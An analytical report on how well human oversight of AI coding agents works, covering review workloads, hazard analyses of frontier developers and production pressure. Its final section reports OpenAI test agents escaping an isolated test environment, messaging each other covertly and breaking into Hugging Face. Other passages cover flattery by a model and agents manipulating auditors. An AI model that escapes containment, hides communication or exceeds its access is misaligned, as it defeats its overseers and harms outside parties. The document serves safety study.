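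Anthropic published these results while making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. But even if developers working on their own projects caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss almost half. On this evidence, a safety case should give ordinary permission prompts very little credit.

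Relying on both the person and the automated check would not have helped much. Auto mode missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those, or about 5%. If people and software had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but the commands the software missed seem to have been harder for people to recognize too.

The comparison here is between an automated check and people who click through prompts. People who read the prompts carefully might do much better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes themselves.

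According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which summarises an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. They may be supervising the work as a whole instead of approving each step, which could work well if they are watching. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust. A company therefore can't treat a long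 record of approvals as evidence that the actions were safe.

Some permission prompts don't tell even an attentive user enough to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt might ask permission to run a setup script without showing what the script does.

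### Reviewing code that AI has written

Code review happens after the agent has finished a change. The reviewer can see the whole change and take more time over it, so review should be a stronger safeguard than a permission prompt. However, the number of changes makes careful review difficult.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many changes. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which reviewers wrote comments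 fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The company's code did not get noticeably worse, and the share of changes that reversed earlier ones declined slightly. Automated review may have made up for the lost human review, or the human review may not have been catching much. He et al. caution that reversals are a poor measure of quality because they miss faults that nobody has found yet. The reversal rate also reveals little about rare, severe failures, which matter most in a safety case but hardly affect an average.

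*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found a similar change in open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per line of code fell to 36% of its earlier level for code changes with detectable AI use, and to 46% for others. Reviewers may have put in as much effort as before. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, so the same number of comments would have meant a rate per line of about 35% of the earlier level. Even so, each change got less attention. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes written by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review.

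Reviewers describe the same pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company and interviewed 24. Of those who answered the question, 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% less often. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and people with complaints may have been more likely to respond.

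These studies measure how much people review and how they feel about it, but not how many faults they find. The trial with planted faults that Barrett and colleagues designed for RobotCorp would measure this.

### What happens when the volume doubles

The missing detection rate would have to be stated for a particular workload, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coding agent produces 1,000 changes a day and 25 reviewers can each examine 20 carefully. They read 500 changes carefully and glance at the other 500. If careful reading catches 80% of harmful changes, a glance catches 20%, and harmful changes are spread evenly, the reviewers catch 50% of harmful changes on average.

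The agent then starts producing 2,000 changes a day. The reviewers still read 500 carefully, but now they glance at 1,500:

average detection = (500 × 0.8 + 1,500 × 0.2) ÷ 2,000 = 35%

If 1 change in 100 is harmful, the number of harmful changes that get through rises from 5 to 13 a day. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that glancing at a change takes no time. If a glance takes a tenth as long as a careful reading, the detection rate falls from 47% to 30%.

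Hiring another 25 reviewers would restore the original rate. The company could also use software to choose which changes people read carefully. If the riskiest quarter of the 2,000 changes contained 80% of the harmful ones, and reviewers concentrated on that quarter, they would catch 68% overall. The safety case would then rely on the sorting software, so it would also need evidence that the software sorts changes reliably.

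Removing permission prompts can make the review queue longer. Anthropic reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more changes. At Adobe and Nuro, agents work in auto mode and hand engineers finished changes to review. Reviewing finished changes may well be a better use of people's attention than answering prompts, but only if there are enough reviewers.

### Automation bias

Extra time doesn't help if reviewers accept the machine's answer without properly checking it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of the scans correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%. Experience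 helped, but a safety case based only on the claim that an experienced radiologist checks every scan would omit the most important number, which is how often that radiologist is right when the AI is wrong.

Radiologists and code reviewers do different work, so these percentages don't apply to the review of coding agents' output. But they do show that a company has to measure how well its overseers perform when the AI is wrong, as with the air traffic controllers and their alert.

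Accountability may reduce automation bias. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less of this bias. However, if reviewers can't get through their queue, holding them responsible for it would mostly determine whom the company blames.

### What a claim about an overseer has to establish

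A claim that an overseer will stop a harmful action depends on five conditions:

| Condition | Evidence for someone who reviews a coding agent's changes |
|---|---|
| Information | Reviewers can correctly explain what a change will do from what they see on screen |
| Competence | Reviewers find planted faults, including faults in code that the agent describes as correct |
| Time | Logs show queue lengths and reading times on the busiest days as well as on average |
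| Authority | Records show that changes stay blocked when a reviewer objects |
| Incentive | Managers reward finding faults at least as much as clearing the queue |

The claim that a person is a safeguard fails if even one condition is missing. A skilled reviewer with plenty of time can't assess a script that the screen doesn't show. Incentives are easy to overlook because someone else usually sets them. One developer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed mentioned needing to merge three changes a week and thought such figures might count for more in performance reviews.

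People's competence can also decline after a company has tested it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomized experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help understood it less well and were worse at finding faults. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and, at short notice, question the people responsible for it, who must answer without using AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it.

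If the staff failed to understand 10% of their projects, 22 randomly chosen audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. A lower failure rate would take more audits to detect. Nobody has yet piloted the method at a frontier developer. The audits measure whether staff understand the code, so a company would still need to plant faults in it to show that people who understand the code catch them.

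European law will require some of the five conditions. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit decisions and policing. Whoever puts such a system on the market must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Where appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

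"Support" could include giving overseers enough time, but neither article sets a workload limit or a minimum detection rate. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act is vague about how much overseers have to understand. A company could probably give its overseers a clear display, a training course and a stop button without finding out how often they notice a mistake.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has moved them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety rules. A coding agent that a developer uses on its own codebase would not normally count as high-risk.

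### Users who rely on the output

Most users have no training as overseers. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief that cited nonexistent court decisions ChatGPT had given him. He had checked them by asking ChatGPT, the same tool that had made the mistake, whether they were real, and he believed its answer.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what they had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. A second group was prompted only about 10 actions picked out by an AI model, including all seven, and blocked 54%, so fewer prompts did not make people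 more careful.

A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about, and blocked only 40% of all unrequested actions. Yet their ratings of their own control did not differ reliably from the other groups' ratings, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of control.

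The simulation put nobody's money or messages at risk, and some participants may have been glad to get the lounge pass. Yan recruited extra people only for the third group, so the assignment was not fully random.

Users can also behave in ways that a developer's tests do not cover. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had done well in automated tests and that a small group of users had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It also admitted that it had not fully recognized how many people had started using ChatGPT for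 deeply personal advice.

Users helped to reveal the problem, because many complained in public within days. But their approval had also contributed to it, because OpenAI had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal in training, and people often like being agreed with. A safety case could count user complaints as a way to detect problems after release, but it would need another safeguard against harms that users enjoy.

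### What a developer knows about operators

Operators decide much of what users and overseers can do. They write the model's standing instructions, connect it to tools and company data, and choose who may use it. With Claude Code, an operator's administrators can set the default permission mode for the whole organization or switch auto mode off. They can also set which places the automated check trusts, add actions for it to block, and make exceptions. One administrator's decision can change the oversight of hundreds of people's work. Garner Health, an Anthropic customer, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees.

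The developer sees only part of how an operator uses its model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can process the requests and answers, but contracts and privacy settings may limit what it keeps or studies. It doesn't normally see whether anyone at the operator reads an answer before acting on it. If the operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer may see nothing.

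Anthropic faced this limit when it compared manual approval with auto mode in real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and another AI model graded them. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These are not rates for ordinary use, and because people chose their own mode, differences in their work might explain part of the gap. The figures also don't cover operators that keep their data private.

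*The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), a review of 333 sources, calls the opacity of AI supply chains a structural barrier to safety. Operators face this barrier too, because they can't see how the developer trained and tested the model. A developer that relies on an operator's reviewers could set their maximum workload in the contract and require regular figures on queue lengths and how many planted faults the reviewers catch. Without such figures, the developer can only assume in its safety case that the reviewers are effective.

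## What does a hazard analysis of an AI developer find?

A developer often can't see how its customers oversee a model, but it can see how its own staff oversee one in internal deployment, where it uses the model for its own work. Outsiders have only the documents the developer publishes. Carlucci and colleagues used such documents to learn how much a hazard analysis could find.

The researchers modelled a generic frontier developer whose AI agent writes and changes the company's own code. They drew the details mainly from publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from two laws, California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act. The hypothetical company protects its models from theft, restricts what some agents can do, monitors their sessions, has people review code before merging it, and gives employees ways to report concerns. The researchers wanted to know which hazards would remain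 despite these precautions.

The researchers use "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably restrict, check, undo or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They did not try to estimate its probability. Catastrophic loss of control has never happened, so there is no past rate to base an estimate on. Nobody has an established way to divide it into steps, and tests of whether models are inclined to cause it are immature. The researchers therefore used three methods to look for hazards without assigning numbers to them.

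### Jobs with no named holder

Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which Fleming set out in a 2015 MIT thesis, is meant for systems still being planned. Analysts begin with a concept of operations, a document describing who will control what, by which actions and with what feedback. They check that every control loop is complete, that somebody holds each safety responsibility, and that controllers who affect the same process coordinate.

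AI developers don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from public sources. From it they listed 21 control relationships and 15 controllers, including people, security software and AI monitors. If the sources didn't name a controller or a feedback channel, they recorded it as absent instead of guessing.

This produced about 50 items where the description was incomplete or inconsistent. The public record is fairly detailed on monitoring and access controls. OpenAI, for example, has reported that it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of about 30 minutes before review. The open questions about these safeguards were mostly quantitative, such as whether 30 minutes is soon enough given how fast an agent works.

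The record is much thinner on management. Four actions had no named controller:

- maintaining the policy on what the model may access;
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and summarising it every quarter;
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator;
- pausing or restricting the model, or moving its work elsewhere, when confidence in it falls.

SB 53 requires the risk assessments, summaries and incident reports, so outsiders might reasonably expect to learn who is responsible for them.

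The sources also describe the software that enforces rules on the agent, but they don't identify who writes the rules. Code reviewers look at one change at a time, so they could approve fifty small exceptions, each for a good reason, while nobody is responsible for checking what the exceptions together allow the agent to do.

An executive-level safety officer can authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit is complete, but Carlucci and colleagues found no named counterpart who can reduce the deployment again. This is the most important finding for a safety case, though their summary slightly overstates the gap. Their table gives the safety officer power to "authorise or restrict" deployment scope when making decisions about scaling, but the sources do not specify who would pull back a model that is already in use. The table also shows no feedback channel for the officer's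 decisions, so it is unclear how the officer would learn that an early deployment was going badly.

A company may well have filled all these roles without saying so, and Carlucci and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Publishing a job title would supply what the documents lack, but it wouldn't show that the person in that job ever stops anything. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on the control of frontier AI, calls for observable evidence that people use their authority to stop things, and does not accept a governance structure as evidence of control.

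In a second pass, the researchers compared the requirements they had derived with evidence such as operational research, press investigations and whistleblower accounts, and marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. They don't report how many requirements received each mark, so readers can't tell how often this evidence settled questions that the developers' own publications left open.

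### Stop commands that arrive too late

For the second analysis, Carlucci and colleagues used STPA, which looks for unsafe control actions and their causes. Their simple control structure had an engineer, a safety and security team and the AI agent as controllers, with the codebase at the bottom. They identified eight hazards, including safeguards too weak for the model's real abilities and an agent that works faster than its overseers can detect and correct problems.

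One unsafe control action is a stop command that comes after the agent has produced something harmful. This can happen even when every component works as designed, for example if the safety team recognizes the problem at once but has to follow a slow approval procedure, or if the warning waits in a queue.

A hypothetical example shows how the delays add up. An agent works for an hour and makes a harmful change after 10 minutes. Monitoring begins when the session ends, and a person sees the alert 30 minutes later, 80 minutes after the change. If approval to stop the agent takes another 20 minutes, the stop command arrives 100 minutes after the change. A test of the command alone might show that it works within a second, but making it faster would barely shorten the total delay.

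Carlucci and colleagues derive the requirement that if the agent is working faster than its overseers can follow, the company must slow it down or hold back its output until they catch up. This is more useful than a faster stop command. In a safety case, "we can stop the agent" would then become a claim that the company can intervene before a harmful change takes effect.

Other scenarios come from the organization. An engineer might know that stopping the agent is the safe choice but expect to be penalized for it at work, or two teams might each assume that the other is dealing with a problem. Stopping an agent unnecessarily can also do harm, because staff may then be slower to issue or obey the next stop command. A developer therefore can't solve the problem just by telling everyone to stop agents more readily.

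In the STPA control structure, both the engineer and the safety team can stop a running copy of the agent, whereas the STECA analysis found that nobody was named to pause the model. These results are compatible, since ending one session is a much smaller decision than withdrawing a model that hundreds of colleagues are using. The delayed stop command is an easier problem than the lack of anyone named to decide on a pause, and the STPA analysis did not examine this harder problem.

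### Safeguards that weaken through ordinary work

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by Erik Hollnagel, deals with normal variation in the work of people and machines. A reviewer is more thorough on some days than others, and an instruction may be clear or vague. Such variation is usually harmless, but occasionally several acceptable variations combine into a serious problem. FRAM analysts call this resonance.

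The analysts divide the work into activities. For each one, they can record what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what regulates it and how much time it has. They then link each activity to those that depend on its output, and consider what would happen if several linked activities were all barely acceptable.

Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities: developing software with the agent, generating the code, merging it, monitoring the agent, providing computing infrastructure, and setting policies. They found that the decision to merge a change was the most exposed. It depends on the engineer's submission, the agent's code and explanation, the company's review rules and the monitor's risk score. Because monitoring happens after a session, the score may arrive after the change has been merged.

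The hazard analysis found four patterns. In the first, the controls weaken together. Exceptions to the agent's permissions build up, staff remove monitoring rules that never seem to catch anything, and the same number of reviewers must check more and more code. Each change makes sense on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the safety margin.

Small declines in each check can have a large combined effect. Suppose the engineer, the reviewer and the monitor each miss 10% of harmful changes, independently of each other. Then 1 in 1,000 harmful changes gets past all three. If each starts to miss 20%, 8 in 1,000 get past. A manager who looked at only one check would see its miss rate double, while the rate for the whole system rose eightfold. Shared causes would probably also make the misses less independent, which would raise the combined rate further.

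In the second pattern, the developer upgrades the model and the agent's behavior changes suddenly, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the previous model. This gap can appear even if the company has kept all its controls in excellent condition.

The third pattern develops over months. The agent reads the existing code before it writes more, and its accumulating work shapes the tests, the documentation and the reviewers' idea of what is normal. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, the tests may miss the faults that result. Reviewers would then be judging the agent's code partly by standards the agent had set.

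In the fourth pattern, a reviewer reads the explanation that comes with each change before or alongside the code, and may then confirm what the agent meant to do instead of independently judging what the code does. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. The planned RobotCorp trial would measure the effect.

The researchers discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic with the assumed safeguards in place and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. It is reassuring that they reported this, because the method would be of little use if every worry counted as a finding.

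FRAM fits this setting imperfectly. It is designed to analyze work as people actually do it, which analysts learn about by watching, but Carlucci and colleagues relied only on published descriptions of how the work is supposed to go. FRAM analysts also normally assume that technology behaves consistently, and the researchers had to drop this assumption for an AI agent. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. All four patterns can arise without an agent that deliberately works against its controls, so the analysis does not show what such an agent would do.

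### What two earlier analyses put inside the boundary

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, started from a safety case sketch that Korbak and colleagues published the same year. The sketch covers an agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company. The safeguards in the sketch are meant to prevent harm even if the agent tries to cause it, an approach known as AI control. Mylius looked mainly at one possible loss, theft of the company's intellectual property.

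Using STPA, Mylius found causes beyond the software. The team running the safeguards might detect an attempted theft but postpone the shutdown because the company is racing to finish a project. Security staff might lack the authority to insist on it. The agent might be able to persuade the human auditor who judges suspicious work, so Mylius questions the assumption that auditors are trustworthy and can't be manipulated. These are all defeaters for a safety case that relies on the shutdown or the auditor.

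He also shows how to turn the results into a safety case. The top claim is that the deployment is safe. It is supported by claims that the company prevents each loss, which are supported in turn by claims that it prevents each hazard. The next levels cover the control actions, the ways they could be unsafe, and the scenarios that could lead to them, followed by evidence that the company has dealt with each scenario. For the postponed shutdown, the lowest claim might be that security staff can stop the agent without permission from the research leadership, and the evidence might be records of drills.

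Mylius hopes this structure will give confidence that the case has missed no cause, but that depends on who is in the control structure. He defines the system as the AI company, but his list of people and components includes no executives, even though one of his scenarios depends on resistance from research leaders.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) covers a much smaller system, made up of human controllers and a single process that contains AI. It deliberately leaves out management and regulators, noting only that they can influence the safety constraints. It starts from the general causes that STPA analysts already look for and adds questions about AI, such as whether the AI might deceive its controllers or change after an update.

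The worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to spot bomb threats in chat messages. In one scenario, the staff depend on the agent so much that they keep using it despite its errors. In another, the agent ignores an instruction because following it would swamp the human analysts with false alarms, and the staff increase the danger by forcing it to comply. An overseer who misunderstands the system can therefore create a hazard by intervening.

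| Analysis | Inside the boundary | Left outside | What it added to its starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mylius | The AI company while the agent is in use | The internet, and testing before deployment | Human and organizational causes missing from a safety case sketch |
| Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues | Human controllers and one process containing AI | Management, regulators, interactions with other AI systems, malicious people | AI-specific causes for STPA's general list |
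| Carlucci and colleagues | The whole developer | Society beyond the company | Missing roles, delays and gradual weakening in a structure built from public documents |

Organizational causes appear in all three analyses, even the one that excludes management. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues mention slow approval processes and the economic cost of switching off a system people depend on. But their diagram contains no manager, so they have no control action to examine and no one to assign a remedy to. The STPA diagram by Carlucci and colleagues has no executives either, although its nominal boundary is the whole company. An analyst who added executives could ask when doubling the agent's workload or cutting the review team would be unsafe.

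The agreement between the three papers is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. They share a method, Sean Fillingham co-wrote two of them, and Mylius helped with both of those.

### Do the findings go beyond model evaluations?

Carlucci and colleagues argue that tests of a model's abilities, alignment or tendencies would not have revealed any of their findings. This is plainly true of the finding about missing authority to withdraw a model, since testing the agent cannot show who in the company has that authority.

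The contrast is less sharp for some of the other findings. Developers also run control evaluations, in which testers tell an agent to attempt something harmful and check whether the monitor catches it. These evaluations cover the model together with some of its safeguards. If testers ran them at normal working speed with the usual staff on duty, they would also measure the delay before a stop command.

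Developers had already disclosed some of the problems. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged gaps in their monitoring, and Anthropic had said that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned behavior. The analysis is still useful because it connects these known problems to particular hazards and shows which safeguards they affect.

The findings also differ in how well the evidence supports them. Anyone can check whether the public documents name a person who can pause the model. The finding that a stop command could come too late follows from the reported delay, if the agent can do harm within that time. The FRAM patterns are predictions. Data from He et al. on a software company only partly support the one about drift, because the safeguards did not all weaken together. Human review became less common, while automated review spread rapidly.

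Carlucci and colleagues say they haven't confirmed that any of these hazards occur in practice. They also decline to rank the hazards, because only a developer has the incident histories and workload figures needed to judge likelihood and severity. They are right not to rank them, but this leaves anyone writing a safety case with a long list of possible defeaters and no indication of which to investigate first.

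Another team might produce a different list. The researchers accept that analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures. They also used language models to check sources, suggest FRAM patterns and generate about 250 STPA scenarios. A separate model instance then grouped these into about 30 general types, though the published table has 35. People reviewed the results, but the researchers warn that the models' suggestions could have influenced which hazards they considered.

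The papers also don't show that STPA is better than another systematic method. Korbak and colleagues never meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was easy to find something missing from it, and Mylius accepts that other methods might have found the same causes. He recommends that developers run a small pilot, and cites one at Google in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, applying STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That judgement was made with hindsight and concerned outages, not loss of control, but the pilot suggests that a first attempt would take a frontier developer very little staff time.

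## Does production pressure push AI developers toward unsafe operation?

Production pressure is pressure from schedule, cost or competition that rewards output over safety margin. It is one possible reason a developer's safeguards might weaken. A hazard analysis can predict that they will weaken, but it can't show that they have or why. Researchers developed the idea of production pressure by studying accidents in older industries, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published enough about their own failures to check how well it fits AI developers. It is fairly easy to find evidence that a company was under pressure or that a safety margin shrank, but much harder to show that the pressure reduced the margin.

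### Rasmussen's three boundaries

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictures everyday work as moving around inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and the limit of safe performance. Managers push work away from economic failure by asking for more output at lower cost, and staff move away from excessive workload by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety limit.

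Managers can see financial problems in the accounts, and staff know when they are tired, but people often can't see the safety limit until they have crossed it. Suppose an engineer starts skipping an hour-long check that finds a serious fault once in 500 times. After 100 skipped checks, she has saved 100 hours, and there is an 82% chance that she has missed no serious faults. She could reasonably conclude that the check was a waste of time.

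Rasmussen thought that several layers of protection could make this worse. Weakening one layer has no visible effect while the others hold, so whether one person's shortcut is safe depends on the shortcuts other people are taking elsewhere. One of his examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people who planned the harbour, the timetable and the loading had each made decisions without seeing how those decisions combined.

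He had little faith in safety campaigns, because they work only while somebody keeps counteracting the other pressures. He preferred to make the safety limit visible and teach people to recognize when they were close to it.

### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. Heat was not supposed to damage these seals at all, but engineers had found damage after the second shuttle flight in 1981 and after later flights. Each time, they studied the damage, found reasons to think the seals still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk.

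The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Deviance here meant departure from the performance the designers had expected. NASA's staff mostly followed its rules, which allowed them to record the damage as acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers withdrew the advice.

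The official inquiry criticised NASA's ambitious flight schedule. Vaughan agreed that production pressure mattered, but she rejected the idea that managers had knowingly risked the crew's lives to stay on schedule. She argued that concern for schedule and cost had become such a normal part of the work that people made concessions to it without noticing.

Seventeen years later, insulating foam broke off *Columbia*'s fuel tank during launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Foam losses violated the design requirements, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers had come to treat them as a maintenance issue that affected the time between flights, not as a danger. In October 2002, a piece of foam had hit a booster on another shuttle. NASA launched the next two missions, including *Columbia*'s last, before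 engineers had resolved the problem.

The evidence of schedule pressure at NASA is strong. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a connecting section for the International Space Station, by 19 February 2004, a deadline the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called "artificial". NASA gave its employees a screen saver that counted down to the date. The board concluded that the deadline had influenced many decisions before Columbia's launch and may well have influenced how managers handled the foam strike.

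Investigators did a lot of work to reach even this "may well have" conclusion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Executive Summary* reports that they examined more than 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) quotes the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, as saying that every manager denied there was schedule pressure, while the "worker bee level" all reported a lot of it.

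### What would count against the theories

If Rasmussen is right, investigators should find that many people made small adjustments that saved time or effort, often without knowing about each other's. If Vaughan is right, they should find a record of people noticing a warning sign, discussing it and repeatedly accepting it. An accident could fit both accounts, as *Columbia* probably does.

Vaughan's explanation would fail for an accident in which nobody had noticed the warning signs, or in which managers knew that a risk was unacceptable and concealed it. Rasmussen's model is harder to refute, because an analyst can decide after any accident that work must have drifted over the limit. A fair test has to measure the safety margin beforehand, for example as the time allowed for testing. It would count against the model if margins usually stayed the same or grew when pressure increased, without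 any special effort to protect them.

A company's safety margin can also shrink even if its working practices don't change. If a new model is much better at finding software flaws than the last one, a test environment that contained the last one may not contain it. Rasmussen listed both fast technological change and aggressive competition among the stresses on modern organizations. In AI, the two are hard to separate because developers compete by making their models more capable.

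### Pressure in the developers' own words

The earliest public evidence came mostly from the press. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for work that had once taken months. Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, and OpenAI said after the first report that it had not cut corners. OpenAI has since changed its models and its testing, so these reports are now mainly useful as history.

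Anthropic's safety policy required new evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one set three days late. It extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work. This could be drift, in which a company relaxes a safety rule because it is inconvenient, or a sensible correction of a rule that made tests worse. One could decide between these explanations by checking whether the later evaluations were more thorough.

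Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026. Earlier versions of its policy had committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These commitments concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

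| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their risk reduction |
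| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

If a company is level with a competitor that has weak safeguards, neither commitment to delay applies. This is also when competition is likely to be fiercest.

Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the world may become less safe. It wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument is reasonable, but it confirms that competitors' behavior affects how much risk the company will accept. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, Anthropic told Business Insider that its policy change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic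 also acknowledges in the policy that work on safety goals "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities".

OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework allowed it to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, as long as OpenAI announced the change and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

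These clauses are evidence of pressure, but they don't show that either company has operated less safely because of them. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This is not a commitment to pause, so a safety case could not use it as evidence that a pause would happen. A case written under version 3.0 would also need an assumption about competitors, because a rival's release could change the decision about a model even if the model stayed the same.

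### What OpenAI's staff knew before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. They got out through Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They had also used it to leave each other messages, although they were supposed to work separately.

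OpenAI published a technical report in August that shows what its staff had noticed beforehand:

| Date | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents kept using Artifactory through June |
| 27 June | Responders traced a suspicious network scan to an ExploitGym run and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
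| 5 July | Responders found that Artifactory had unauthorized administrator-level changes | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | Leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the message board | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |
| 19–20 July | Another alert led staff to evidence linking the agents to the attack | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and informed Hugging Face |

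The agents reached the internet again on 8 July, a day after the evaluations resumed, and attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. By then, some OpenAI staff had known about the message board for more than six weeks.

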